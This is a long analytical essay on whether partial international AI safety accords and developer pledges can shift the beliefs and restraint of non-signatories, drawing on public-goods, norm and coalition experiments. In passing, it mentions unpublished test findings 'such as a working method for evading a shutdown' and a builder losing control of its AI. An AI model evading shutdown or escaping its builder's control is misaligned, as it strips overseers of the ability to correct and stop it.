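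When both players knew the amount, showing followers the leader's choice had no significant effect on total contributions. In the 30-pence rounds, followers contributed only a third of the time when the leader had contributed, and never when she had not. Since most leaders did not contribute, followers did so 9% of the time, compared with 27% when they could not see the leader's choice.

In an earlier experiment by the same researchers, leaders' visible choices also raised contributions, but the results could not show whether followers were learning from the leader or returning a favour. The 2007 comparison suggests that learning was the main reason, but with only four sessions in each condition, the experiment could have missed a small effect of returning favours.

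The leaders were not entirely candid, either. They sometimes contributed in 30-pence rounds, when a follower who copied them earned 60 pence but would have earned 70 by keeping the money. Copying still earned followers more on average, because other contributions came in 60-pence rounds. Likewise, an outsider could be right to respond to signatures in general, even though some signatories want the outsider to do more than its own interests justify.

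Meidinger and Villeval (2002), in *Leadership in Teams*, found that leading by example worked more through reciprocity than through signalling. Potters and colleagues point out that the game was more complicated and the players interacted repeatedly, which probably left more room for reciprocity. Frontier developers also deal with one another repeatedly, so an outsider that follows a signatory's restraint may be returning a favour without having become more worried about AI.

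An outsider that becomes more worried may still not hold back. Hermalin's model leaves out the possibility that one person's contribution makes another's less necessary. Potters and colleagues note that if the model included this, leading by example would often reduce contributions. If the signatories make a pledge that requires sacrifice, an outside government might conclude both that AI is dangerous and that the signatories are dealing with it.

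### When outsiders cannot see the cost

Two conditions in the Nottingham experiment may not hold for AI. Followers knew that the leader had better information, because the experimenter had read the rules aloud, and they knew that contributing cost her 40 pence.

Anthropic's case shows how the second condition can fail. In September 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI companies to improve their models more slowly. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) says that AI's growing ability to build its successors was speeding up progress. Anthropic is in a good position to know this, but outsiders can hardly observe it. *Who gets to set AI’s speed?*, in The New Indian Express, notes that a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where it is answering questions about recipes.

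What Anthropic would give up is much less clear. The company committed to admitting "embedded evaluators", outside experts with access similar to that of employees, whether or not its rivals did the same. But Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work without sacrificing commercial advantage or the American lead. That makes pacing more attractive to potential signatories but makes their signatures weaker evidence of the risk, because if they lose nothing by restraint, they might agree to it even if they thought the danger was small.

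In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that the company sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing, but adds that at other times it doesn't, and that sometimes it has little choice. To judge these claims, an outsider would need to know what Anthropic would otherwise have earned or released, and when.

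### Where the inference breaks down

The table applies the earlier example to some harder cases. The outsider starts at 20% in each, and the other probabilities are invented.

| Case | Chance of signing if risk is severe | Chance of signing if it is not | Estimate after a signature | Estimate after no signature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Costly pledge, informed developer | 0.8 | 0.2 | 50% | 6% |
| Signatory with nothing to lose | 0.95 | 0.95 | 20% | 20% |
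| Developer that dislikes one clause | 0.2 | 0.05 | 50% | 17% |
| Leader that wants rivals to slow down | 0.8 | 0.6 | 25% | 11% |

**A signatory with little to lose.** A government with no large AI developer can sign a limit on training runs without giving anything up, so outsiders can't assume that signing involved a sacrifice. The same can be true of a developer if the text demands little. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reports that the French presidency's communiqué on the Paris Call gave no timetable or system of sanctions. A company that already tested its models thoroughly could have signed while giving up very little.

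An outsider may wrongly assume that a developer refused to sign because it thinks the danger is low, when the developer accepts the risk claim but objects to another clause. In the table, the disputed clause stops the developer from signing three times out of four, whatever the risk. A refusal is then weak evidence about the risk, though a signature would be as strong as before. *US, UK refuse to sign AI summit communique calling for 'global governance'* (Katz, 2025) reported that Britain declined to sign the February 2025 Paris statement because it could not agree to "all parts" of it. The refusal alone reveals little about how dangerous the government thought AI was.

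Fear of rivals can also keep a country from signing. At a summit in A Coruña, Spain, 35 of more than 80 countries endorsed a non-binding declaration on military AI, but the United States and China declined. Officials said that countries that limited themselves could fall behind less constrained rivals, according to Gamereactor's *United States and China refuse to sign international military AI declaration*. A government could refuse for that reason even if it believed that military AI is extremely dangerous.

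An outsider that has seen the same test results as the signatory has already taken them into account, so the premise that the leader knows more does not hold. This matches the Nottingham condition in which both players knew the amount. Google builds frontier models itself, so it would probably learn less about the risk from OpenAI's signature on the Paris Call than a government without such a developer would. It might still learn something if OpenAI had seen a failure that Google's own models had not yet shown.

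An outsider may think that a leading company would sign a pledge even if the risk were low, because a general slowdown would protect its lead. The outsider then can't tell from the pledge whether the company is worried about the risk. The Nottingham game largely ruled out this motive, because a leader gained nothing by persuading a follower to contribute when the return was zero. In an AI race, however, a developer can gain customers from a rival's delay even if the danger is imaginary.

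### The suspicion that restraint serves the leader

Chinese commentators responded to Amodei's September essay in this way. An editorial in Global Times, a state-run newspaper, called it a "Cold War playbook", according to The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (2026). In another Global Times article, *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), the telecoms analyst Ma Jihua says of American companies, "They all want others to slow down while they keep running." A state-run newspaper is better evidence of the official line than of what Chinese leaders privately believe, but other governments and companies can read the argument too.

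*Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that Amodei's essay urged the American government to refuse China powerful AI chips and the machines that make them, pursue smugglers, and stop Chinese users from reaching foreign data centres remotely. These measures would help American companies stay ahead whether or not AI is dangerous, so a request for them is poor evidence of danger.

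Chip controls may also make warnings about AI risk less persuasive. The New Indian Express describes a model of a two-player race in which the leader pauses while the follower sprints to catch up. In the model, the follower stops sprinting when it comes to see a catastrophe as more harmful, rather than when it has fewer chips. If that is right, chip controls may slow the follower down, but they also give it a reason to dismiss the leader's warnings, which might otherwise have persuaded it to slow down voluntarily.

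Critics in the United States have a similar suspicion. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race when it called for a slowdown, and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Appearing responsible might help the sale, so even a promise that does nothing to slow rivals could have a commercial motive. But a signature with a mixed motive still raises the estimate in the table from 20% to 25%.

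Countries that are behind in AI can face a similar suspicion about their motives. *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties* (McBride and Thierer, 2025) argues that many countries are trying to hold back American AI, and that rivals would use any limits on it to catch up. An American official who agrees will learn little about the risk when a country that is behind signs a treaty that mainly restrains the leading one.

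A pledge can convince outsiders that AI is dangerous without encouraging them to show restraint. The Korea Times reported that Chen Yixin, the head of China's Ministry of State Security, wrote in September 2026 that certain nations and organisations could now use AI to find software vulnerabilities at scale. He cited the capabilities of technology from Anthropic and OpenAI. An official who reads a pledge as proof that a rival's AI is powerful may want to build similar AI sooner. To encourage restraint, the pledge has to convey that the builder itself could lose control of the AI.

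### What an accord must make visible

Showing outsiders the evidence is the simplest way to change their beliefs about the risk. Libnanews reports that the Paris Call would put non-sensitive test results in a public directory. If those results are convincing, outsiders hardly need to infer anything from who signs. Signatures matter more for findings too sensitive to publish, such as a working method for evading a shutdown.

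For such findings, outsiders need some assurance that the signatories know something. Embedded evaluators could confirm that a developer has seen a dangerous failure without releasing the details. But thezvi reports that companies have not given evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property. And an evaluator would probably not convince Chinese officials if they saw it as part of the American industry.

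Outsiders also need to be able to see what a signatory gives up. If a developer publishes a release date, signs an accord and then postpones the release by four months, they can see at least part of this. They learn much less if the developer only promises to go more slowly than it otherwise would have. Signatories could also ask governments that stay out to state separately whether they accept the accord's account of the risk. A government that rejected only the inspection clause could then say so, and others would be less likely to take its absence as a sign that the risk is low.

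A signatory will find it harder to show that it is not simply trying to hold others back. The most convincing evidence would be to restrain itself while its rivals remain free to race. But in the ten-state example, unconditional promises made it easier for a member to leave and exploit the rest. A promise that takes effect only when rivals join is safer for the signatory, but a leader trying to protect its position would offer the same thing.

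## Social norms: how an agreement changes what people think is expected

A non-signatory that doubts what the signatories say about the risk may still come to think that others expect it to show restraint. For example, even if the Paris Call did not change what Google's managers believe about AI, they would find it more awkward to refuse outside testing if customers, employees and regulators now thought that responsible developers allow it.

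A social norm is a group's shared view of how its members should behave. Several research teams have measured how agreements and rules change such views, and whether people then act differently. Their participants were students, online workers, farmers and foresters, so the results are about individuals rather than governments.

### What others do and what they approve of

What an outsider expects others to do (its empirical expectations) can be far from what it expects others to think one ought to do (its normative expectations). In *Social Norms with Private Values*, d'Adda, Dufwenberg and colleagues (2020) studied a game in which one player has €10 and can give any part of it to another player, who receives double. They showed 98 students in Milan some earlier participants' opinions about the right amount to give, then asked what the others in the room would think and do. On average, the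 students expected the others to consider €4.02 the right amount but to give only €2.35.

A government could similarly believe that most other governments disapprove of rushing a new AI model to market but would still let their own developers do it. An accord with no timetable might strengthen the belief about disapproval without changing the belief about what governments would allow. If developers quietly lengthened their testing without an accord, that second belief might weaken while the first stayed the same.

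When what people expect others to do conflicts with what they think others approve of, they seem to go more by what others do. d'Adda and colleagues cite an experiment by Bicchieri and Xiao (2009) with this result, but they warn against concluding that approval has no influence, because people also infer what others value from how they behave. For an AI accord, the result suggests that signatories who openly ignore their promises would badly damage any norm they had hoped to create.

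### Weighing the payoff against the norm

Economists usually model a norm by adding one term to a person's payoff:

value of an act = payoff + *γ* × *N*

Here *N* is how appropriate the group judges the act to be, and *γ* is the weight this person puts on appropriateness. Someone with a weight of zero chooses the act with the highest payoff. *N* is the same for everyone in the group, but *γ* can differ from person to person.

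In the ten-state example, an outsider loses 7 by showing restraint. Suppose others rate how appropriate each choice is on a scale from −1 to 1. Before any agreement, they rate restraint at 0.5 and carrying on as usual at 0, a gap of 0.5. After some states sign, the rating for restraint rises to 0.8 and the rating for carrying on falls to −0.7, so the gap grows to 1.5.

For an outsider with a weight of 5, the pull of the norm rises from 2.5 to 7.5. This is more than the 7 the outsider would lose by holding back, so it now holds back. For an outsider with a weight of 4, the pull rises from 2 to 6, which is less than 7, so it still does not hold back.

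Before the agreement, only an outsider with a weight above 14 would have held back. Afterwards, a weight of about 4.7 is enough, so the agreement changes the conduct only of outsiders whose weights lie between those figures. But it may still affect an outsider with a weight of 4. A reward or penalty worth a little over 1 would now persuade that outsider to hold back, whereas before the agreement it would have taken more than 5.

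### What an informal agreement does to a norm

This model is hard to test from people's choices alone, because a strong norm and a weak norm that people weigh heavily can produce the same behaviour. In *A Meeting of the Minds*, Krupka, Leider and Jiang (2014) therefore measured the norm with one group of University of Michigan students and observed the choices of another.

The 62 students in the choice experiment played two games, each for ten rounds and with changing partners. In the Double Dictator Game, both players started with 20 units and could send each other up to ten tokens. Each token cost the sender 2 units and gave the receiver 6. If both sent everything, each ended with 60 units, but whatever the other player did, a player earned more by sending nothing. In the Bertrand Game, both players picked a whole number from 0 to 100. The player with the lower number earned that number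 and the other earned nothing. If they tied, they split the number. Two players who both picked 100 got 50 each, but either could have earned 99 by picking 99 while the other stayed at 100.

Before each round, the players said whether they wanted an agreement, which nobody would enforce, to make the choice that was best for the pair. A computer decided at random whether the round allowed agreements. If it did, and both players had said yes, they had an agreement. Players said yes almost nine times in ten, so those who got an agreement were not an unusually cooperative minority.

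To measure the norms, the researchers recruited 356 other students, who read about one of the games, either with an agreement in place or with no chance to make one. They rated how socially appropriate each choice was on a six-point scale. A rater earned $15 for giving the same rating as a randomly chosen rater, and $4 less for each point of difference. This gave raters a reason to report what they thought the group believed rather than their own view.

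In the Double Dictator Game without an agreement, raters thought sending nine tokens was about as appropriate as sending ten. An agreement to send ten raised the rating for ten, lowered the rating for nine to roughly neutral, and lowered the ratings for all smaller amounts. The change was sharper in the Bertrand Game. Without an agreement, raters approved most of choosing 50, apparently because they saw it as a sensible compromise between generosity and risk. With an agreement to choose 100, they considered every lower number inappropriate, even 99.

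Players with an agreement also behaved differently, sending 50% more in the Double Dictator Game and choosing numbers 61% higher in the Bertrand Game. They expected much more of their partners too, so the agreement had changed what players thought others would do as well as the norm.

Krupka and colleagues estimated the monetary value of these effects by fitting the norm model to the choices. Honouring an agreement was worth an extra $1.58 to players in the Double Dictator Game, about 10% of what they earned in a session, and an extra $20.02 in the Bertrand Game, about 120%. The larger figure is hard to take literally because it exceeds any sacrifice a player could have made. At 15 cents a unit, nobody could win more than $14.85 in a round of that game.

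### Norms, guilt and lying

Apart from following a norm, people might keep an agreement because they would feel guilty about giving a partner less than the partner expects, or because they dislike lying. To compare these explanations, the researchers also asked players what they thought their partners expected of them. In the researchers' model, guilt lowers a player's utility when the player falls short of that expectation, and lying lowers it more the further the player's act is from the one promised.

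The table shows how well each explanation fits the choices, measured by the Bayesian information criterion, a standard score that penalises extra parameters. Lower scores are better.

| Explanation | Double Dictator Game | Bertrand Game |
|---|---|---|
| Money only | 2,982 | 5,552 |
| Money and dislike of lying | 2,928 | 5,511 |
| Money and guilt | 2,574 | 5,223 |
| Money and norms | 2,759 | 4,996 |
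| Money, guilt and norms | 2,446 | 4,971 |

Norms explained players' choices better than dislike of lying in both games, and better than guilt in the Bertrand Game. Guilt fit better in the Double Dictator Game, but the difference was not statistically significant. Players stated their partners' expectations only after choosing, and some may have adjusted their answers to match what they had just done, which would make guilt seem to explain choices better than it did. Adding norms to the guilt model improved the fit in both games, so norms seem to have influenced choices independently of guilt, and perhaps also by affecting what players thought their partners expected.

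A state that has not signed an agreement has made no promise to break, so a dislike of lying gives it no reason to hold back. Guilt might give it one, but only if the signatories had come to count on its restraint and it knew that. A social norm could in principle apply to an outsider as much as to a signatory, since people can consider an act inappropriate whoever does it.

### Following a rule that helps nobody

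Gächter, Molleman and Nosenzo (2025), in *Why people follow rules*, studied how much people care about a norm when they have made no promise and nobody is watching. They ran a series of experiments with 14,034 participants, most of them American online workers. In the basic task, each participant moved a circle across a screen to a traffic light and then to a finish line. Participants started with money worth $1 and lost some of it every second. The instructions gave a rule to wait for the green light, but also made clear that participants would earn the most by not waiting. Following the rule cost them about half of what they could have earned. Breaking it carried no penalty and affected no one else.

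Of the 4,970 participants who went straight to the task, 70% waited. Of the 2,762 who first answered questions about what waiting would cost, 58% waited. In an abstract version with no traffic light, 60% of 1,251 participants followed the rule.

In separate experiments, Gächter and colleagues asked people whether they would follow the rule under different assumptions about everyone else. Of 158 participants, 35% said they would follow it if fewer than a fifth of others disapproved of breaking it, and 56% said they would if more than four-fifths disapproved. The researchers asked another 159 participants about what others did instead of what they approved of, and the share rose from 29% to 56% as more of the others followed the rule. The two kinds of expectation therefore had broadly similar effects. The researchers estimate that about 23% of people follow the rule regardless of what others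 do or think, and that about 30% follow it if enough others do or approve. Close to a third did not follow it under any of the assumptions.

If outsiders to an AI agreement were like these participants, it would mostly influence the conditional group. Some outsiders would hold back without it, and others would ignore it however many states signed.

Bad examples had more influence than good ones. In another experiment, participants did the task while watching up to six others do it, or nobody. When they watched nobody, 77% followed the rule. Watching a group in which everybody followed it made no significant difference. But a single rule-breaker in a group of two or more reduced the share by about eight percentage points, and when all six people in a group broke the rule, it fell to 55%. A smaller study with 490 new participants suggests one reason: seeing others break the rule made breaking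 it seem less inappropriate, though it did not change how appropriate people thought it was to follow it.

Suppose a prominent developer outside an AI agreement releases a powerful model without outside testing and faces few consequences. In the norm model, this narrows the gap in appropriateness. If the gap shrinks from 1.5 to 1.3, the pull on an outsider with a weight of 5 falls from 7.5 to 6.5. That is below the cost of 7, so this outsider goes back to carrying on as usual.

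Giving the rule a purpose raised compliance a little. When breaking the rule cancelled a $1 donation to the Red Cross, 61% of participants followed it, compared with 55% in a new run of the basic task. Adding a 10% chance of losing all their earnings made almost no difference, while a 90% chance raised the share to 78%.

The paper notes that an experimenter stated the rule, that nearly all participants came from one online labour market, and that a task requiring a sacrifice other than waiting might give different numbers. The stakes were also tiny. A company that delays a model by two months could lose far more than 50 cents, so the share of people who respect an arbitrary rule at that price is weak evidence of how many firms would respect a costly one.

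### When people disagree about what is right

The raters in Michigan largely agreed on what an agreement required. Governments do not agree on what AI safety requires, and d’Adda and colleagues looked at what such disagreement does to behaviour. In their model, the amount that a person considers appropriate is a weighted average:

*N* = (1 − *α* − *β*) × own view + *α* × normative expectation + *β* × empirical expectation

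(Here *N* is an amount rather than a rating.) They assume that *α*, the weight on what others think is right, falls when others disagree among themselves. The person then relies more on the other two terms, especially their own view.

Suppose two outside developers have to decide how long to test a new model. One thinks two months is right and the other thinks six, and both believe the average view in the industry is four. This example sets *β* to zero and leaves out the cost of testing. With *α* at 0.5, the developers settle on three and five months. If disagreement in the industry reduces *α* to 0.2, they settle on 2.4 and 5.6 months. The average is still four months, but the gap between them grows from two months to 3.2.

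To test this, the researchers used the game in which the recipient gets double. Players saw one of three selections of earlier participants' opinions about the right amount to give, then decided how much of their €10 to give. In the baseline selection, the opinions clustered around an average of €4.32. The second had a much lower average, €0.63. The third had nearly the same average as the baseline, €4.18, but the opinions were widely scattered.

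Players who saw the low average gave about €1.40 less than those who saw the baseline, a drop of almost half. The average gift from those who saw the scattered opinions did not differ significantly from the baseline group's. Their gifts varied more, as the model predicts, but the evidence for this is weak (*p* = 0.07), and another test found no significant difference between the two distributions. With about 50 givers in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect.

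The researchers could not confirm that generous people became more generous and selfish people more selfish. To test this, they needed to know each player's own view, so in another version of the experiment they asked about it before the players gave anything. The selections then had no effect on average giving, possibly because thinking about what is right makes people act on their own answer and pay less attention to everyone else's. Governments usually deliberate for months before they take a position on a treaty, so they may be less open to this kind of influence than a student who has just seen a chart.

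A visible split between signers and non-signers might have the same effect as the scattered opinions. This is an inference, because the players saw opinions about an amount of money, whereas a list of signatories shows only who joined. But a government that had assumed broad agreement on AI safety would have had to reconsider when the United States stayed out of the February 2025 Paris statement. If it then put less weight on what others think, a cautious government would become more cautious and a relaxed one more relaxed. Average restraint might not change, but the risk could still rise if one careless developer can cause a disaster for everyone.

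A government that had expected almost no one to sign might instead see the statement's 58 signatures as a sign of surprising agreement. An abstention like Japan's from the Paris Call should make views look less divided than an open refusal would. A refusal may do more harm by changing outsiders' impression of the average view than by making views look divided, because the low average had a much larger and clearer effect on giving than the scattered opinions did.

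### Agreements as focal points

An agreement can also influence people who do not care about approval, by creating a focal point, which is an option that people choose because they expect others to choose it. Two friends who lose each other in a strange city might both go to the main railway station, although neither has any duty to be there. A number in an accord could work similarly. If the signatories settle on eight weeks of outside testing, a non-signatory that wants to match the rest of the industry no longer has to guess how long its testing should last.

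*Collective agreements and social norms in impure public goods provision* (Nainggolan, Oude Lansink and colleagues, 2026) tested non-binding agreements as focal points with 141 farmers and foresters in Greece and Italy. Participants played in groups of 8 to 12. Each had 50 tons of plant material and chose how much to supply to a biorefinery. Supplying it was risky but paid better on average than a safe sale, and it earned a bonus for the whole group. If the group supplied less than 30% of its total, or an average of 15 tons each, anyone who had supplied material lost money on it.

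After five rounds with no agreement, some groups voted on a minimum contribution before each round, and the median vote became the agreed minimum. In the other groups, the biorefinery's owner suggested a minimum of 15 tons. Participants in both types of group could still supply less than the minimum.

In the groups that voted, average contributions rose from 29.75 tons to 33.16 (*p* = 0.049). In the groups with a suggested minimum, they rose from 29.92 to 30.61, which was not a significant change. But the difference between the two increases was not significant in a simple test, and was significant only at the 10% level in a regression with control variables. No group played all ten rounds without a minimum, so some of the increase in contributions may have come from practice.

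It is unclear whether voting itself made the difference. The agreed minimum averaged about 26 tons, far above the suggested 15, and a suggestion of 26 might have worked just as well. Nainggolan and colleagues recommend testing this. Contributions tended to be lower in groups whose votes were more spread out, which fits the idea that disagreement weakens a norm. But there was no significant difference in supply between participants who saw all the votes and those who saw only the median. This is weak evidence against the inference about visible splits, as only about 35 people were in each group.

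Nainggolan and colleagues cite other experiments, by Kocher and colleagues (2016) and Abraham and colleagues (2025), suggesting that non-binding agreements can reduce total contributions, because people who would have given more cut back towards the agreed minimum. Alt and colleagues (2023) found that agreements succeed only when they are binding. The proposed explanation for some of the failures is that the agreed minimum was too low. In some of these experiments, the lowest proposal became the minimum for everyone, and it was below what people were already giving.

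An AI accord could lead developers outside it to lower their safety standards. When every signatory has to accept the text, the agreed standard may be closer to the lowest proposal than to the median one. An outside developer that already tests its models for six weeks might see a four-week standard in the accord and conclude that four weeks is enough.

Focal points also work best when people gain from doing the same thing as others. Customers and regulators can compare test results more easily if everyone reports them in the same format, so an outsider might adopt a common format just for convenience. Delaying a training run is different because, in the ten-state example, an outsider that holds back loses 7 however many others do the same. Knowing what the signatories have agreed therefore gives it no reason to match them. The farmers' game was between these two cases, since each participant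 needed the others to help reach the threshold but could then leave more of the work to them.

### Whether the norm reaches an outsider

Most of these participants were covered by the agreement or rule in their study, unlike a state that has not signed. The students in Michigan had made the agreement themselves, the farmers had voted on a minimum or received one meant for them, and the online workers read a rule that applied to them. The students in Milan were the closest to outsiders, since they learned the opinions of strangers and had agreed to nothing. Their giving changed a good deal when the average opinion did, which is some reason to think signatories' views could influence a state that has not signed. But the strangers were judging the exact choice the students faced, while signatories may only be stating what they expect of one another.

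In the Double Dictator Game, raters marked down a player who sent nine tokens after promising ten, even though sending nine was as generous as it had been before the agreement. They were enforcing a norm of keeping one's word, and an outsider to an AI accord can reply that it never gave its word. To change what is expected of outsiders, the accord would have to persuade people of a broader norm, for example that any developer of powerful AI ought to admit outside testers, whether or not it has signed. None of these experiments shows that an agreement among some people creates such a norm for the rest. Researchers can test that only in groups where some members commit and others do not. The evidence on whether governments respond to such norms as individuals do comes from earlier treaties.

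## Experiments in which only some participants commit

A government that does not join an AI accord can stay silent about it, object openly, or act against it, for example by funding a larger training run while the signatories hold back. It can also combine these, for instance by racing without ever criticising the accord. A government that denounces the accord may still test its models carefully.

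Experiments rarely cover more than one of three behaviours: silence, dissent and harmful conduct. In coalition experiments, people who do not join keep their money and never have to explain why. In conformity experiments, dissenters openly disagree with a group but do not harm it. Staying out of a treaty can involve both refusing to contribute and disagreeing openly, so the results are easier to interpret if these three behaviours are kept apart.

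### When members can vote down a partial coalition

*Institution Formation in Public Goods Games* (Kosfeld, Okada and Riedl, 2009) reports an experiment with 22 groups of four people in Amsterdam. In each of 20 rounds, every player had 20 points to keep or put into a common pot. Each point in the pot gave each player 0.4 points in half of the groups and 0.65 points in the other half.

Players first said whether they were willing to bind themselves to contribute all 20 points. Those who were willing learned how many others were, then voted on whether to form a coalition, which a single no vote could block. If the coalition formed, its members contributed everything and split a cost of 2 points, while outsiders contributed whatever they liked.

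The table shows what players would earn if outsiders contributed nothing, and how often the willing players formed a coalition. If no coalition formed and nobody contributed, each player would earn 20.

| Players willing to commit | Member earns (0.4) | Outsider earns (0.4) | Went ahead (0.4) | Member earns (0.65) | Outsider earns (0.65) | Went ahead (0.65) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15 | 36 | 1 of 34 | 25 | 46 | 15 of 40 |
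| 3 | 23.3 | 44 | 15 of 65 | 38.3 | 59 | 22 of 59 |
| 4 | 31.5 | – | 79 of 114 | 51.5 | – | 90 of 99 |

A coalition needed at least three players to benefit its members in the 0.4 groups, and at least two in the 0.65 groups. Players could have formed 164 partial coalitions that large, but they voted down 112 of them (68%).

Kosfeld and colleagues attribute this mainly to a dislike of unequal earnings. In the model they use, a player's satisfaction is her own earnings minus *α* times the average amount by which the other players are ahead of her. In a 0.4 group, each member of a three-member coalition earns 20.7 points less than the outsider and the same as the other two members, so the others are ahead of her by an average of 6.9 points. The coalition raises her earnings by only 3.3 points, so she votes against it if her *α* is above 0.48. In a 0.65 group, the outsider is just as far ahead,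 but the coalition raises each member's earnings by 18.3 points, so she would need a much stronger dislike of inequality to reject it. The votes fit this explanation. Three willing players went ahead 37% of the time in the 0.65 groups and 23% in the 0.4 groups.

But free riders do not explain every rejection, because players in the 0.4 groups also voted down 35 of the 114 coalitions that would have included everyone. One no vote could block a coalition, so a minority of players could stop most of them. If three willing players each voted yes 61% of the time, independently of one another, they would go ahead only 23% of the time.

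The rejections made it less attractive to stay out. In the ten-state example, outsiders do better outside because the four members carry on without them. Suppose three players in a 0.4 group are willing to commit. If they always went ahead, the fourth would earn 44 points by staying out and 31.5 by joining. But three willing players usually did not go ahead, while four usually did. At the rates in the table, and if nobody contributes when a coalition fails, the fourth player earns an average of about 25.5 points by staying out and about 28 by joining. In a 0.65 group, the averages are about 34.5 and 48.6. These figures are rough because groups in which someone often stayed out may have been less cooperative in other ways.

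Players seem to have understood this. Of the 227 coalitions that formed, 169 included all four players, and by the last round, players who were willing to commit thought there was a more than 70% chance that everyone else was willing too. But insisting on full membership often meant having no coalition. One formed in only 43% of rounds in the 0.4 groups and 60% in the 0.65 groups, though the share rose as players gained experience.

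Signatories to an AI accord could make the same threat, refusing to go ahead unless a particular outsider joined. The outsider would have to believe that the signatories preferred no accord to a partial one. Players in the laboratory could risk rejecting a partial agreement because they would get another chance a few minutes later. Governments that expected even a partial accord to prevent a disaster would find it much harder to reject one, and the outsider would know that.

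Politicians sometimes lose faith in an agreement when a major country stays out. Kosfeld and colleagues mention that when the United States withdrew from the Kyoto Protocol, a climate treaty, in 2001, Australia's environment minister said he did not think the treaty would succeed. The players, by contrast, voted down coalitions that would have worked.

Coalitions are also much harder to form in larger groups. Detemple and Kosfeld (2025), in *The detrimental effect of group size on institution formation*, found that coalitions almost never formed in groups of eight or twelve. This may be partly because a coalition of everyone needs more players to agree in a larger group. In the 0.4 groups of the 2009 experiment, players were willing to commit 82.5% of the time, and when everyone was willing, the votes were consistent with each player voting yes 91% of the time. If players decided independently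 at those rates, a coalition of everyone would form 32% of the time in a group of four, 10% in a group of eight and 3% in a group of twelve. An AI accord that needs only two or three governments with leading developers might therefore have a reasonable chance of including all of them, while one that needs a dozen would have to go ahead without some of them.

### What outsiders contribute when a coalition goes ahead

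Dannenberg, Lange and Sturm, in *On the Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods*, gave members no chance to vote a coalition down. They ran their experiment with 500 students in Magdeburg, Germany, who played in groups of ten for ten paid rounds. Each player chose a contribution from 0 to 100 and earned

10 × (everyone's contributions) − (own contribution)²

A player who cares only about money should contribute 5, whatever the others do. If everyone contributes 5, each earns 475. If everyone contributes 50, which is best for the group, each earns 2,500.

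The first rule that the researchers tested required each member to contribute the amount that was best for the coalition, five times the number of members. With three members, each contributes 15 and earns 575, while each outsider contributes 5 and earns 775. An outsider who joined as the fourth member would earn only 700, so outsiders have no incentive to join. A member who left would still earn 575, so members gain nothing by leaving.

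The researchers also tried a rule that required half as much from members. In theory, six players should have joined. Under another rule, members saw how many players had joined, and each then proposed a minimum contribution. The lowest proposal became binding on all members, though any of them could contribute more. In some groups, all ten players had to take part, and the lowest proposal was binding on everyone.

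| Rule | Average number of members | Average contribution in the whole group |
|---|---|---|
| No coalition | – | 12.3 |
| Members contribute what is best for the coalition | 3.5 | 12.1 |
| Members contribute half of that | 3.2 | 8.5 |
| Lowest proposal binds members | 5.1 | 14.8 |
| Lowest proposal binds everyone | 10 | 22.1 |

Letting members set the terms attracted outsiders, but asking for less did not. This is probably because players could join before knowing whether they would have to contribute a lot, then agree on a low minimum if too few others joined. Players were also less likely to join after a round with a high minimum. The lowest proposal did not reduce contributions here, although it had in some of the experiments that Nainggolan and colleagues cite. But there were only ten groups for each rule, and the increase from 12.3 to 14.8 was significant only at the 10% level when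 the researchers compared groups.

The averages in the table imply that outsiders contributed at most about 9 each. Under the first rule, the ten players contributed 121 in total in an average round. A coalition of 3.5 members would account for about 61 of this, leaving about 60 from the 6.5 outsiders, or roughly 9 each. If the coalition's size varied between rounds, members together contributed more than 61 on average, and outsiders contributed less than 9 each. The same calculation for the half-contribution rule gives just under 9. Outsiders probably contributed more than the 5 that would have earned them the most, because their average could be that low only if the coalition's size varied a great deal.

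So outsiders contributed at most about 9, while players in groups without a coalition contributed 12.3. The coalition may not have made outsiders cut back, because players chose whether to join, as developers do, and the more generous ones may have been more likely to join. If those who joined would have contributed about 18 each without a coalition, the outsiders would have contributed about 9 with or without one.

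*Voluntary Partnerships For Equally Sharing Contribution Costs* (Buso, Di Cagno and colleagues, 2022) also found that outsiders did not always free ride. Players could join a partnership whose members split the cost of their contributions equally. In theory, partners should have contributed everything and outsiders nothing, but some partners contributed less and some outsiders contributed something. Partnerships still increased total contributions considerably.

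### When one player missed the agreement

Unlike members of the Amsterdam coalitions, states can usually break their commitments, so it matters whether having an outsider makes signatories less likely to keep theirs.

*Conformity Preferences and the Rawlsian Sense of Justice*, by Cecchini Manara, Faillo and Sacconi, describes a related experiment by Faillo, Ottone and Sacconi (2015). Three active players each claimed 15, 18 or 20 of the group's 60 tokens, and a fourth, passive player got whatever was left. All four players had to agree on how to divide the tokens before they knew who would be active. Almost every group agreed on 15 each. Nobody enforced the agreement, so an active player could still claim 20.

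In some groups, the researchers then replaced one member with a player who had made an agreement in another group. Players in these groups complied less often than players in groups that had stayed together, and they expected less compliance from one another. It made no significant difference whether the remaining members learned what the newcomer's old group had agreed.

The newcomers had not refused anything, and nearly all of them had agreed to the same equal split elsewhere, yet their presence weakened the agreement. An outsider that had made no promises might weaken it more, but the experiment did not test that.

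One explanation is that people keep promises mainly when they expect others to do so. Players' choices in this experiment depended more on what they thought others would do than on what they thought others considered right. But Vanberg (2008), in *Why do people keep their promises*, found that people also value keeping a promise for its own sake. The two findings are compatible if people feel obliged to those they made the promise to. A player who agreed to take 15 tokens had not promised this to the newcomer. A signatory to an AI accord might likewise keep its word to other signatories but feel less obliged to hold back when its main rival never signed.

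An agreement is also easier to keep when it requires little sacrifice. Cecchini Manara and colleagues describe an earlier game, by Sacconi and Faillo (2010), in which two active players decided how much of €12 to leave for a passive one. When groups had agreed on an equal split, 43 of 64 players kept to it, and when groups had agreed that the active players should take everything, 29 of 30 did. An accord that requires only what already suits its signatories may therefore hold even if a rival stays out, but this would be weak evidence that a demanding accord could.

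### Seeing others take, abstain or give

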